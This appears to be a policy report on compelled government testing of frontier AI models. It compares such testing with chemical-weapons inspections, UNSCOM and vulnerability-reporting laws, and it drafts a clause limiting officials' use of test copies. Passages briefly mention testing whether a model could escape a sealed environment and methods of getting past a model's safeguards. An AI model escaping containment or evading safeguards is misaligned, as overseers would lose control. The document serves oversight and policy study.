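That exchange would suit AI testing well. A developer could refuse to hand over its weights if it offered another way to answer the officials' question, such as running their experiment on its own computers while they watched. If it offered nothing, the refusal would count against it. Random selection would also suit AI testing. A developer might have several hundred saved versions of a model from different stages of training. If testers could pick five at random, hiding a bad version would be risky, and the testers would not need access to all of them.

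No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, and governments have only practised them, so nobody can be sure how well managed access works under real suspicion.

#### Software that ignores everything else

An ingenious limit is built into the inspectors' laboratory equipment. A gas chromatograph separates a sample into its components, and a mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of each one into charged fragments, whose pattern can identify the chemical. A chemist with this machine could learn a good deal about a company's secret process. OPCW inspectors can instead run the software in a blinded mode. The machine still measures everything in the sample, but the software displays only matches with a library of chemicals the inspectors are entitled to look for.

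A model test could work similarly. A program could run several thousand tasks and report only the dangerous ones on which the model passed a threshold fixed in advance. Officials would learn that the model could take over a power station's network, but not that it was unusually good at writing tax software. Such a program could run in, for example, the secure enclaves that Google and outside testers tried in August 2026.

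However, a blinded test can detect only what is in its library. The treaty's lists did not include Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, so a library built only from those lists would have missed them. AI testers face this problem more often, because new abilities appear with almost every generation of models.

#### The Confidentiality Annex

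The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidential information. The OPCW may require only the information it needs, and its inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective. Their final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the treaty. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A country can also reject an individual inspector in advance without proving bias. This objection is far easier to make than the one the European Commission's regulation gives developers.

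Under Article VII of the main treaty, governments that receive confidential information from the OPCW may treat it only in connection with their rights and duties under the Convention. The EU's AI Act has no such use restriction, but enforcement under the Convention is limited. If a leak occurs, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can lift the immunity of a guilty employee, but the annex frees the organisation itself from liability.

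### Warrants and compensation in the American law

When the United States joined the treaty, Congress had to decide how foreign inspectors could enter private American property. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the government to seek the owner's consent first, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must get a warrant. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant and must tell the judge how the plant was selected. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant backed by probable cause.

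The government has to prove more when an inspection is more intrusive and prompted by suspicion. A testing law could have the same two levels, with a light check before a standard test of every new model and a heavier one before officials demand weights from a developer they suspect. But the judge normally hears only the government's side, so a company that wants to dispute the scope may get its chance too late.

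The act also bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency from accompanying the inspectors. Congress presumably worried that a treaty visit would turn into a general search for violations. Keeping other regulators out of the building is a crude but practical purpose limit, because officials who aren't there can't notice something and use it later. However, the law does let officials copy a plant's compliance records, and CustomsMobile's *§ 721.1*, a copy of the regulation, shows that other agencies "of competent jurisdiction" may ask for them too.

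If an inspector steals a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation, even though the inspector works for an international organisation. Because the theft would usually be almost impossible to prove, Congress requires the company only to present a plausible initial case that someone took or revealed its information without permission. The government must then disprove it. The court considers, among other factors, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

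That last factor would help a developer whose unreleased training method appeared in a competitor's model six months after a government test. It would also produce some false claims, because AI companies often reach the same idea independently. Compensation also helps only the developer. If criminals used stolen weights to shut down a hospital, paying the company for its lost trade secret wouldn't help the patients, so a right to sue can't replace security.

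### UNSCOM and the listening equipment

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and make sure Iraq destroyed them. The commission had few specialists of its own and no intelligence service, so governments lent it staff, equipment and surveillance flights, with the United States lending the most.

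Iraq hid documents and materials from UNSCOM's inspectors, and the organisations that moved them often also guarded Saddam Hussein. By the mid-1990s some inspectors had concluded that they could only find the hidden items by listening to those organisations' radios. American, British and Israeli intelligence services helped them. The same receivers picked up messages about trucks full of missile parts, which UNSCOM needed, and messages about where Saddam would sleep, which were useful to anyone planning to kill him.

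In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's security forces. In March the *Post* added that US agents had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and intercepted Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission. American officials said their support had been meant to help the inspectors. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for anyone.

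Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the start and ended cooperation altogether in the autumn of 1998, before the stories appeared, so the disclosures can't explain that decision. The inspectors left that December, just ahead of American and British air strikes. But Iraq had long accused them of spying, and the disclosures gave it evidence. They also strengthened the argument of Security Council members that already wanted to end the inspections, and UNSCOM never went back.

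Inspectors returned only in November 2002, after almost four years in which nobody had been on the ground to check Iraq's claims. They worked for a new body, UNMOVIC, whose staff answered to the UN and not to their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors tips without getting secrets in return. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because of weapons that its own investigators later concluded Iraq had mostly destroyed in 1991. The loss of inspectors had left both sides with much less evidence, though it would be too much to blame the war on the listening equipment.

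American AI testing depends on intelligence agencies, as UNSCOM did. The NSA has hacking expertise that CAISI can't match on its budget, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The agency could reasonably help design a test, and its staff may be the only people able to judge a new attack. The danger is that they also bring the attack back for the NSA to use. Blix's rule would let NSA specialists suggest tasks and methods to civilian testers while keeping working exploits out of the NSA's operations.

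A developer legally required to admit testers can't expel them as Iraq expelled weapons inspectors, but it can cooperate grudgingly. If it came to believe that the tests were helping an espionage programme, it might stop volunteering odd results from its own research and answer each order as literally as possible. That would hamper testers, who rely heavily on developers to tell them where to look.

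### Where the comparison breaks down

OPCW inspectors need only a small chemical sample, which is not itself a weapon. Their analysis uses up part of it, and nobody can make more from what is left without a laboratory and the right ingredients. But a government that takes a copy of a model that is good at hacking has the entire capability. It can make a thousand more copies in an afternoon, and the developer can't count them.

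A live virus would be a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow more of it from a single vial. Biologists often inactivate a dangerous virus before sending it to another laboratory for study. Similarly, API access lets testers study the model's behaviour without giving them anything they can reproduce. Unlike an inactivated virus, however, a model with its safeguards off is still dangerous while the connection is open.

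Export audits and chemical inspections also have a clearer endpoint than tests of AI models. An export auditor checks whether a machine reached its buyer, and is finished if the machine is on the factory floor. A chemical inspector checks whether a listed substance is present. An inquiry into what a model can do has no such endpoint, and managed access offers little help if nobody can tell which secrets are unrelated to the inquiry.

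Officials can narrow their questions, as in the invented request to test whether Model M could escape a sealed environment. But if they only ever ask about dangers they already know, they will miss the AI equivalent of a Novichok. One answer is to separate screening from investigation. Every new model could go through a short, broad set of tests for anything alarming, run through an API, with a fixed end date and no access to the weights. If something turned up, officials would need a new order to investigate further, naming the ability and explaining why the broad tests hadn't settled the matter. Officials would still learn a lot from the broad tests about a company's product that has nothing to do with danger, so blinding matters most at that stage.

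The treaty also depends on reciprocity, which compelled testing lacks. Germany lets inspectors into its chemical plants partly because they also visit plants in China and the United States. An American developer ordered to open its model to the European Commission gets no such assurance about its Chinese competitors, though their weights may already be public. The chemical industry had years to help shape managed access before the treaty took effect, while the EU's detailed rules on access to models went from draft to law in about five months.

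## How inspection powers and their results come to serve other aims

Mission creep is easy to suspect but hard to prove, though the disclosures about UNSCOM in Iraq came close to proving it. Nobody has published comparable evidence about AI testing, but the agency at the centre of the American testing scheme also wants the models for its own work.

### The NSA as tester and user

The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend US government networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models. A developer can stay out of the testing framework but can't refuse this designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

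The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. An agency that has a use for models that can hack might prefer a low threshold, since that would bring more of them in for testing. There is no sign that the NSA has acted on such a preference, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

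On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models", and added that the agency would take advantage of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests, so the remark doesn't show that testing and use have merged. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved or whether any of them had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the testing programme was fully running.

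He may have been thinking of a different policy altogether. Three days after the testing order, President Trump signed a directive on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Among other things, it requires officials to:

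- change their buying procedures within 120 days, to close the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff can use
- set up joint exchanges through which the agencies can share data and models
- have the NSA help write standard methods for testing AI used in national security
- make sure that no company can switch off or degrade a model that personnel depend on for their missions

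These aims are ordinary for a government buying software but poorly suited to testing. A test copy should stay with a few named people and be deleted when the test ends, whereas the directive favours wide sharing and access that the developer can't withdraw. The directive doesn't mention the testing order or specify whether a model supplied for a test may go into one of the exchanges. A developer should get a written answer to that question before handing over a copy.

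The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls civil liberties "non-negotiable", while *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, says the directive "pays lip service" to them. Keeping the directive's promises would not prevent the reuse of a developer's test copy, because they concern only censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

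#### What the reports about Mythos establish

The NSA had Mythos Preview by April, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had blacklisted Anthropic (Axios, *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The NSA was one of 40 organisations with access and was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft software (Curry, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, 2026). It was also scanning its own systems. At that point, nobody outside the agency knew whether it was using the model to attack anyone.

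According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, adds that it isn't clear whether the engineers take part in active operations.

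None of this shows that the NSA got Mythos through the testing programme. The agency had the model by April, two months before the testing order. Anthropic gave it access directly and sent engineers to help, so the company knew the agency was using the model. The reports also don't show that the NSA's aims grew over time, since the agency may have had offensive uses in mind in April and journalists may have learned of them later.

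The case establishes a motive. If the NSA received a test copy of a better model tomorrow, the agency would already have people who knew how to use it against foreign networks.

### China's 48-hour rule

The clearest parallel to compelled AI testing is a Chinese rule on software flaws. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before a fix is ready, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. The rule is officially about managing security flaws in network products, but hackers can also use unfixed flaws to break in, and testing an AI model's hacking ability can uncover many of them.

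Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the information can go:

1. A company reports a flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The rule requires the ministry to share it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with the national computer emergency team.
3. The emergency team has its own database and gives partner organisations access to reports in it.
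4. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is a military contractor connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

Each step can reasonably be explained as defence. An emergency team can't warn anyone about flaws it hasn't heard of, and security companies can use early reports to detect attacks before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso think the industry ministry's system probably improves China's defences. But a report made to protect customers can end up with an intelligence service without any official breaking a rule.

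Some of the reports also seem not to be reaching the people who could fix the flaws. The emergency team published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 in its database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. One foreign company that obeyed the rule told the researchers that it received no reports in return of flaws others had found in its products, and that reports from China had fallen sharply.

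#### How far the evidence goes

Cary and Del Rosso show convincingly that an office of the security ministry could obtain the reports, but not that it used one to attack anybody. They infer that it did from the recipients' work, arguing that organisations with ties to offensive hacking "would be negligent" if they didn't use what they had. That is a reasonable guess about a spy agency.

The supporting evidence is suggestive too. After the rule took effect, Microsoft saw China-based groups using more previously unknown flaws, and it called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The number of published flaws may have fallen because someone is hoarding them or because the emergency team is waiting for fixes before it publishes. The researchers couldn't inspect the industry ministry's database, which is open only to Chinese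 nationals with a Chinese phone number, so they don't know which users can read which reports.

Other accounts are more definite. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states as fact that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* treats the Atlantic Council report as clear evidence that state-sponsored hackers receive the information. Both may well be right, but the published evidence on the 48-hour rule doesn't trace any single flaw from a company's report to an attack.

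There is better evidence about related channels. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in a separate database that the security ministry runs and found that serious flaws appeared there late, which suggested that the ministry was passing them to its hackers first. After the analysis was published, the ministry removed the historical data from its website. Leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include a conversation about asking the police ministry for previously unknown flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. A researcher who studied the logs called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

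It's also debatable whether the Chinese case is creep. The security ministry's bureau had been getting early access to software flaws for about twenty years, and the rule itself requires the industry ministry to share reports, so intelligence use may have been one of the aims from the start. That makes the case more useful to someone judging a new testing law, because public documents showed much of the route the reports would take. A reader could trace it by looking up who received the reports and who those recipients shared them with.

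### The European version of the worry

In October 2023, cybersecurity experts warned that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, would create a similar risk. The draft required software makers to tell government agencies about an unfixed flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting it. The experts' letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that this would give dozens of agencies a live list of unfixed flaws. Nothing in the draft restricted offensive use of the flaws, and the signatories thought almost no member state had transparent oversight that would catch such use. EFF, a digital rights group that joined 56 experts in signing, feared that governments would add the flaws to their offensive arsenals.

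The experts wanted lawmakers either to remove the reporting duty or to change it. Their changes would ban agencies from using or sharing the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes, require a report only once a fix was public, exempt flaws found by good-faith researchers, and follow an existing international standard on disclosure.

The final law, which the European Union adopted in 2024, keeps the 24-hour deadline. Companies have had to comply since 11 September 2026. Reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time, and the national team normally passes them on to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The articles on reporting do not ban using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes.

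The experts got some of what they wanted. The law's preamble exempts flaws that good-faith researchers find. Information about unfixed flaws may go only to those who need to know, under strict security protocols. The law also lets companies provide details in stages. The first warning can be very brief, the second report after 72 hours needs only general information about the flaw, and a detailed description isn't due until 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. That last rule probably prevents more misuse than the security protocols, because an agency can't misuse details it hasn't received. The protection is incomplete, though, because a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw from knowing that it exists, as the experts pointed out in their letter.

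The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets a national team delay passing a report on if, for example, the maker expects a fix within 72 hours or the report would be enough to build an attack. The team can also hold a report back from another country's team that hackers have compromised or that seems unable to keep secrets. The regulation doesn't list the case where the other team is secure but shares reports with its country's intelligence agencies.

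The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which are worth less to an intelligence agency. It has applied for less than three months, which is too short to show whether the experts were right.

### Four ways an aim can widen

At the NSA, the worry is that knowledge gained from testing models could serve intelligence operations without anyone deciding to divert it, even within a single office. The agency's cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and defence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. If the same people evaluate a model and plan operations, a specialist who learns during an evaluation how to get the model past a certain kind of firewall will still know it when she works on a foreign network.

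**The information is valuable to someone else.** China's reports of software flaws interest spies, but they lose their value quickly. American security researchers found that flaws were fixed an average of nine days after being reported in 2018–2019, so an agency that wants to exploit one has to act fast or keep the software's maker from hearing about it. A test that finds thirty flaws in a router therefore creates pressure to do one or the other within days, probably before any committee has met.

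**The purpose is vague.** "Security" covers both fixing a flaw in a model and exploiting it. If an order to test a model gives "national security" as its purpose, an official who passes the results to an operations team may sincerely believe he is following the order, in which case there is no moment at which the aim changes.

**A crisis makes the old limits look too narrow.** *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) describes months of private talks about encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and state secrets private. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but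 it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

A pause may have been the right decision, since the damage could be enormous if China stole such work. But Executive Order 14409 set up only voluntary tests of hacking ability, and asking companies to stop a line of research or turning models back goes well beyond testing. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has its own interest in what the companies found. Officials who widen their role in an emergency usually have a good reason, which makes people reluctant to ask when the wider role will end.

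The table lists signs that would help an auditor, legislator or developer notice these changes early. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so the last column gives something to check before accusing anyone.

| Mechanism | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency has two jobs | Testers also work on operations, or report to someone who does | Few people have the skills | Staff lists and who received the test results |
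| Information is valuable elsewhere | Testers find a flaw, but the software's maker hears of it late or never | Testers are still confirming that it is real | The dates of discovery, internal sharing and notice to the maker |
| Vague purpose | Officials can't name a result that would end the test | The model is new and they don't yet know what to look for | Whether each extension names a new question |
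| Crisis | Officials make new demands under an old order, with no end date | There was no time to write a new one | Whether they sought proper authority once the emergency had passed |

The dates are probably the most useful evidence. Recorded Future drew its conclusion about the Chinese database from dates alone. The staff lists are harder to interpret, because a small testing body may have to borrow people.

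### Why intelligence agencies should take part

Defenders of the NSA's role would say that most of this gets the danger backwards, because the real scandal would be a government that knew a model could break into its networks and did not tell the people who protect them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence.

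They can make this case by citing the need for expertise alone. To judge whether a model's attack would work on a well-defended network, it helps to have broken into one, and few people outside intelligence agencies have done so legally. CAISI could hardly afford to hire many of them. If the government barred anyone with operational experience from testing, the tests would get worse, and testers might clear a dangerous model for release.

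Early knowledge also matters. Breaking Defense notes that models like Mythos can reveal flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so Anthropic gave 150 organisations involved in cyber defence a preview before any wider release. Mythos also found flaws in classified American systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*.

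No one can completely separate defence from offence either. To find out whether Iran could use a model to attack an American power station, a tester has to try the attack on a realistic copy of one. The tester will learn something that would also work on an Iranian power station, and a rule against learning it would effectively ban the test.

The encryption episode supports this side of the argument as much as the other. The companies' disclosures led the NSA to issue guidance and to warn the public sooner than even the companies expected. A civilian tester without codebreakers might have taken longer to understand the disclosures. Kosiba has also said that people will always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law.

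These arguments strongly support having NSA specialists help with tests and warning defenders as soon as testers find something. Himes wanted the Commerce Department involved too, at a time when spy agencies and Commerce were reportedly arguing over who should do the testing. The arguments are much weaker for using a test copy in operations. The NSA got Mythos by dealing with Anthropic, which could set terms, and apparently obtained exceptions to some of them. An agency that can get a model that way doesn't need to use the testers' copy.

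Officials would be tempted to use a model obtained for testing for other purposes when its developer had refused to allow those uses, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. If a law had forced Anthropic to deliver a copy for testing, officials could have used it as they wanted without persuading Anthropic to agree.

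## Writing limits on use, sharing and retention

A legislature that requires developers to hand over models for testing can also forbid officials from using them for anything else. Most laws on business secrets only stop officials from revealing what they learn to outsiders, and leave the government fairly free to use it.

### Why a secrecy rule is not enough

The main American secrecy rule is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2015). A federal employee breaks it if he "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The act covers secrets learned through an official examination, so it would apply to a tester who posted the design of an unreleased model online. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government has to prove that the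 defendant was a federal employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that a law or official policy forbade it.

A tester who secretly uses a model with its safeguards off to break into a foreign ministry's network doesn't violate the Trade Secrets Act, because he has disclosed nothing. His agency might also be able to send the model to an intelligence service, because the act forbids only disclosures that no law authorises. The act doesn't cover most ordinary outside contractors. The developer can't enforce it either, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the act gives companies no right to sue, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

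Article 78 of the EU's AI Act leaves much the same gap, so neither law is a good source for this part of a testing statute.

### Four laws that restrict use

Some older laws do limit what officials may do with information, and their exceptions matter as much as their main rule.

| Law | What officials may use the information for | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition regulation, Article 28(1) | "only for the purpose for which it was acquired" | Exchanges with national competition authorities and courts |
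| US statistical confidentiality law (CIPSEA) | "exclusively for statistical purposes" | The company's informed consent, if the agency head also approves |
| US law on critical infrastructure information | The purposes of that law, such as analysing threats and warning about them | Written consent, criminal cases, Congress and its auditors |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | "solely for" a list of purposes that starts with cybersecurity | None outside the list, but the list includes threats to life, serious economic harm and some crimes |

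The shortest rule is in the European Union's competition regulation, Regulation 1/2003, which covers secrecy in a separate paragraph. Its best feature is that the restriction still applies after information is shared. The Commission and national competition authorities may share confidential material with each other, but the recipient may use it as evidence only to apply competition law, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. The rules are stricter when an individual could face punishment. If the sender's law has no similar penalty for individuals, the recipient can't use the material to imprison anyone.

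A drafter should copy this wording instead of referring to the article, because the Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

A legislature that wants to allow more than one use of information can name the laws that the information may be used to apply. For example, Article 36 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Better Regulation reproduces, lets the Commission use large online platforms' reports of planned acquisitions to apply that act and the EU and national merger rules.

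#### Statistics

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects information that companies and individuals give statistical agencies under a promise of confidentiality. Under the version in the U.S. Code, an agency must warn the public before collecting information it wants to use for a nonstatistical purpose. The original law, the U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002), also names uses that do not count as statistical, including regulation and law enforcement. A list of forbidden uses is worth copying because officials can't easily convince themselves that a listed use is allowed.

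The law has two weaknesses when applied to AI testing. Its criminal penalty, which can be five years in prison, covers officials who wilfully disclose information but not those who misuse it inside the agency. The law also restricts disclosure only of information in identifiable form. A sales figure is fairly harmless once the company's name is removed, but an attack written by a model works just as well without the developer's name.

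#### Critical infrastructure

The law on critical infrastructure information encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in infrastructure such as pipelines and power grids. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), President Bush had proposed only an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and a House committee added limits that industry wanted on how the information could be used, including in civil lawsuits. Congress evidently understood that restricting officials' use of information was a different protection from keeping it from the public.

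The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024) probably would not cover information from compelled testing. It covers information that a company submits voluntarily with an express statement asking for protection. Its definitions exclude information used in licensing, permitting or regulatory proceedings, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary.

A legislature can compel companies to provide information and still restrict its use, as a newer US law on reporting cyber incidents does. According to PolicyRisk, governments generally may not regulate a company using information they obtained only from its report, unless they let companies meet a regulatory duty by reporting. A testing law couldn't copy that ban, because regulators test models partly to decide whether to restrict them.

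#### The 2015 act and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of hacking with the government or each other. Any federal agency may receive the information, but only for purposes listed in the Act, one of which is identifying a security vulnerability. That wording would be loose in a testing law, because an agency may identify a flaw either to fix it or to exploit it.

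The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods, with some gaps, and it is now in force until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that industry groups want it renewed until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not agree to a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes the head of an industry alliance, who has seen little change in sharing so far but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

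If the act lapses again, its expiry clause keeps the use limits in force for information the government already holds. A testing law needs the same clause, because otherwise the rules protecting a model could expire while a government laboratory still has a copy.

### When a broken promise costs the government money

The wording of a use restriction can also decide whether a developer gets compensation if officials ignore it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expensive health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. The EPA wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without payment, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

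The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It then looked at what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- **Before October 1972**, the pesticide law made no promise about use or disclosure. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the EPA would keep the data to itself, so there was no taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, a company could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing them or considering them for another applicant. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
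- **From October 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the EPA would use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms, so there was no taking.

For the first period, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The justices held that the Act prohibited unauthorised disclosure but gave no assurance about how the agency would use the data internally. A developer that hands over its model weights under a rule that only bans unauthorised disclosure would probably get the same ruling.

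If the testing law instead says that officials may use the model only for the evaluation in the order, but they lend it to a military unit anyway, the developer has a much better claim. Congress could weaken that restriction for future models, but it might have to compensate developers if it did so for models they had already delivered.

This may not protect a developer much. A taking is lawful if the government pays, and the justices refused to block the EPA's use of the data because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards. The payment might be no more than a fair licence fee, which wouldn't deter an agency that badly wanted the model.

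No court has decided whether an AI testing law that promises developers no protection can defeat their takings claims by announcing its harsh terms in advance. Monsanto accepted the later terms in return for permission to sell a dangerous product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a similar government benefit. A developer under a testing order may get nothing in return for its model, so it could argue that advance notice doesn't defeat its claim.

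### The "wall" before September 2001

American intelligence history provides the best argument against strict limits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) let a special court approve wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists under looser rules than those for criminal wiretaps, if the purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. Courts and the Justice Department worried that prosecutors would use FISA to avoid the criminal rules. The department therefore limited contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors, a separation known as "the wall", and issued written procedures for it in 1995.

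The procedures allowed more sharing than many FBI agents believed. In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda who had entered the United States. An agent in New York who was investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole wanted to join the search. FBI headquarters told him he couldn't, because he was a criminal investigator. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar was one of the hijackers on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

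The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, which had not barred the agent from searching. Nobody knows whether he would have found al-Mihdhar in time. But the case shows that a limit on sharing can do harm even where it doesn't apply, because officials who fear punishment for sharing tend to share less than the law allows.

Congress removed much of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations in October 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The Justice Department then wrote looser procedures, but the surveillance court tightened them in May 2002, partly because the government had admitted errors in about 75 applications. These included false statements about how well the FBI had kept the two kinds of investigation separate.

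The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review reversed that decision in November 2002 in *In re Sealed Case*, the first case it had ever heard. It held that the 1978 act had not required the wall. Officials could use FISA surveillance to help prosecute spies and terrorists, but not to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence.

The ruling against the wall still kept a purpose limit. The wall had separated teams that were often pursuing the same terrorists. A rule that stops a testing body from lending a model to a military command separates people with quite different aims, so the 2001 failure is much weaker evidence against it. The failure is still a reason to tell testers plainly what they may share without asking anyone, such as a warning to a hospital that its software is unsafe.

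### Designing an emergency exception

The agent in New York needed a same-day answer from someone with authority to give it. A testing law should therefore name one person who can approve an exception, such as the head of the testing agency, and a deputy for absences. The body that wants the information should not make the decision.

The decision-maker also has to leave a written record. The errors in the FISA applications were found because the FBI had made written statements that others could check. In a real emergency the approval can be oral, if a record follows within 24 hours and states the facts, the recipient, and why officials couldn't wait. A judge can then review it within days. The encryption talks between the NSA and AI companies suggest that an emergency may have no obvious end, so each approval should lapse after a week unless the judge extends it.

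The emergency exception should cover information but never the model, because a later review can't undo what officials have learned. People responding to an attack mostly need to know what to switch off or repair, and if they also want the model, they can ask the developer for it. That could delay the response, and the developer might refuse even though a government laboratory already had a copy. But if the laboratory could release its copy in an emergency, any agency that wanted the model would have an incentive to claim there was one.

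### A model clause

The periods below are suggestions, and a legislature would have to fit the clause to its own courts and agencies.

> (1) "Test material" means the model, every copy or altered version of it, login details, and everything else that testers receive, produce or learn in the test, whether or not it identifies the developer. "Findings" means the test's conclusions, without the prompts, training examples or attack code behind them. (2) The agency and its contractors may use test material only to answer the question in the testing order, decide on safety measures for the model, warn people at risk, and enforce the duty to give access. They may not use it for intelligence collection, military operations, purchasing, trade policy or training other models. (3) The agency may share findings with another public body for a use that (2) permits, if that body first agrees in writing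 to follow this clause. It may share other test material only if the developer consents in writing and the head of the agency approves. It may tell a prosecutor that it suspects a serious crime, but may supply test material as evidence only if the crime is a breach of the duty to give access. (4) If testers find an unknown flaw in another company's software, the agency must report it to that company within three working days of confirming it, and before telling any other public body. It may then warn defenders, without naming the model's developer or explaining how to exploit the flaw. No public body may use what it learns from the test to exploit the flaw. (5) Within seven days after the test ends, the agency must delete the model, all copies and altered versions, and all login details, and its head must certify this to the developer. The agency must delete methods of getting past safeguards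 after one year, and all other test material except the findings after three years. (6) If a specific threat to life or essential services cannot wait for a court, the head of the agency may allow a defensive use of test material, or sharing for such a use, that (2) to (4) forbid. The head must record the facts, recipient and reasons within 24 hours and send the record to the court. The permission ends after seven days unless the court extends it. It cannot cover sharing the model or login details, or running the model for another purpose. (7) The power to order tests ends three years after this law takes effect, but (1) to (6) continue to apply for as long as anyone holds test material.

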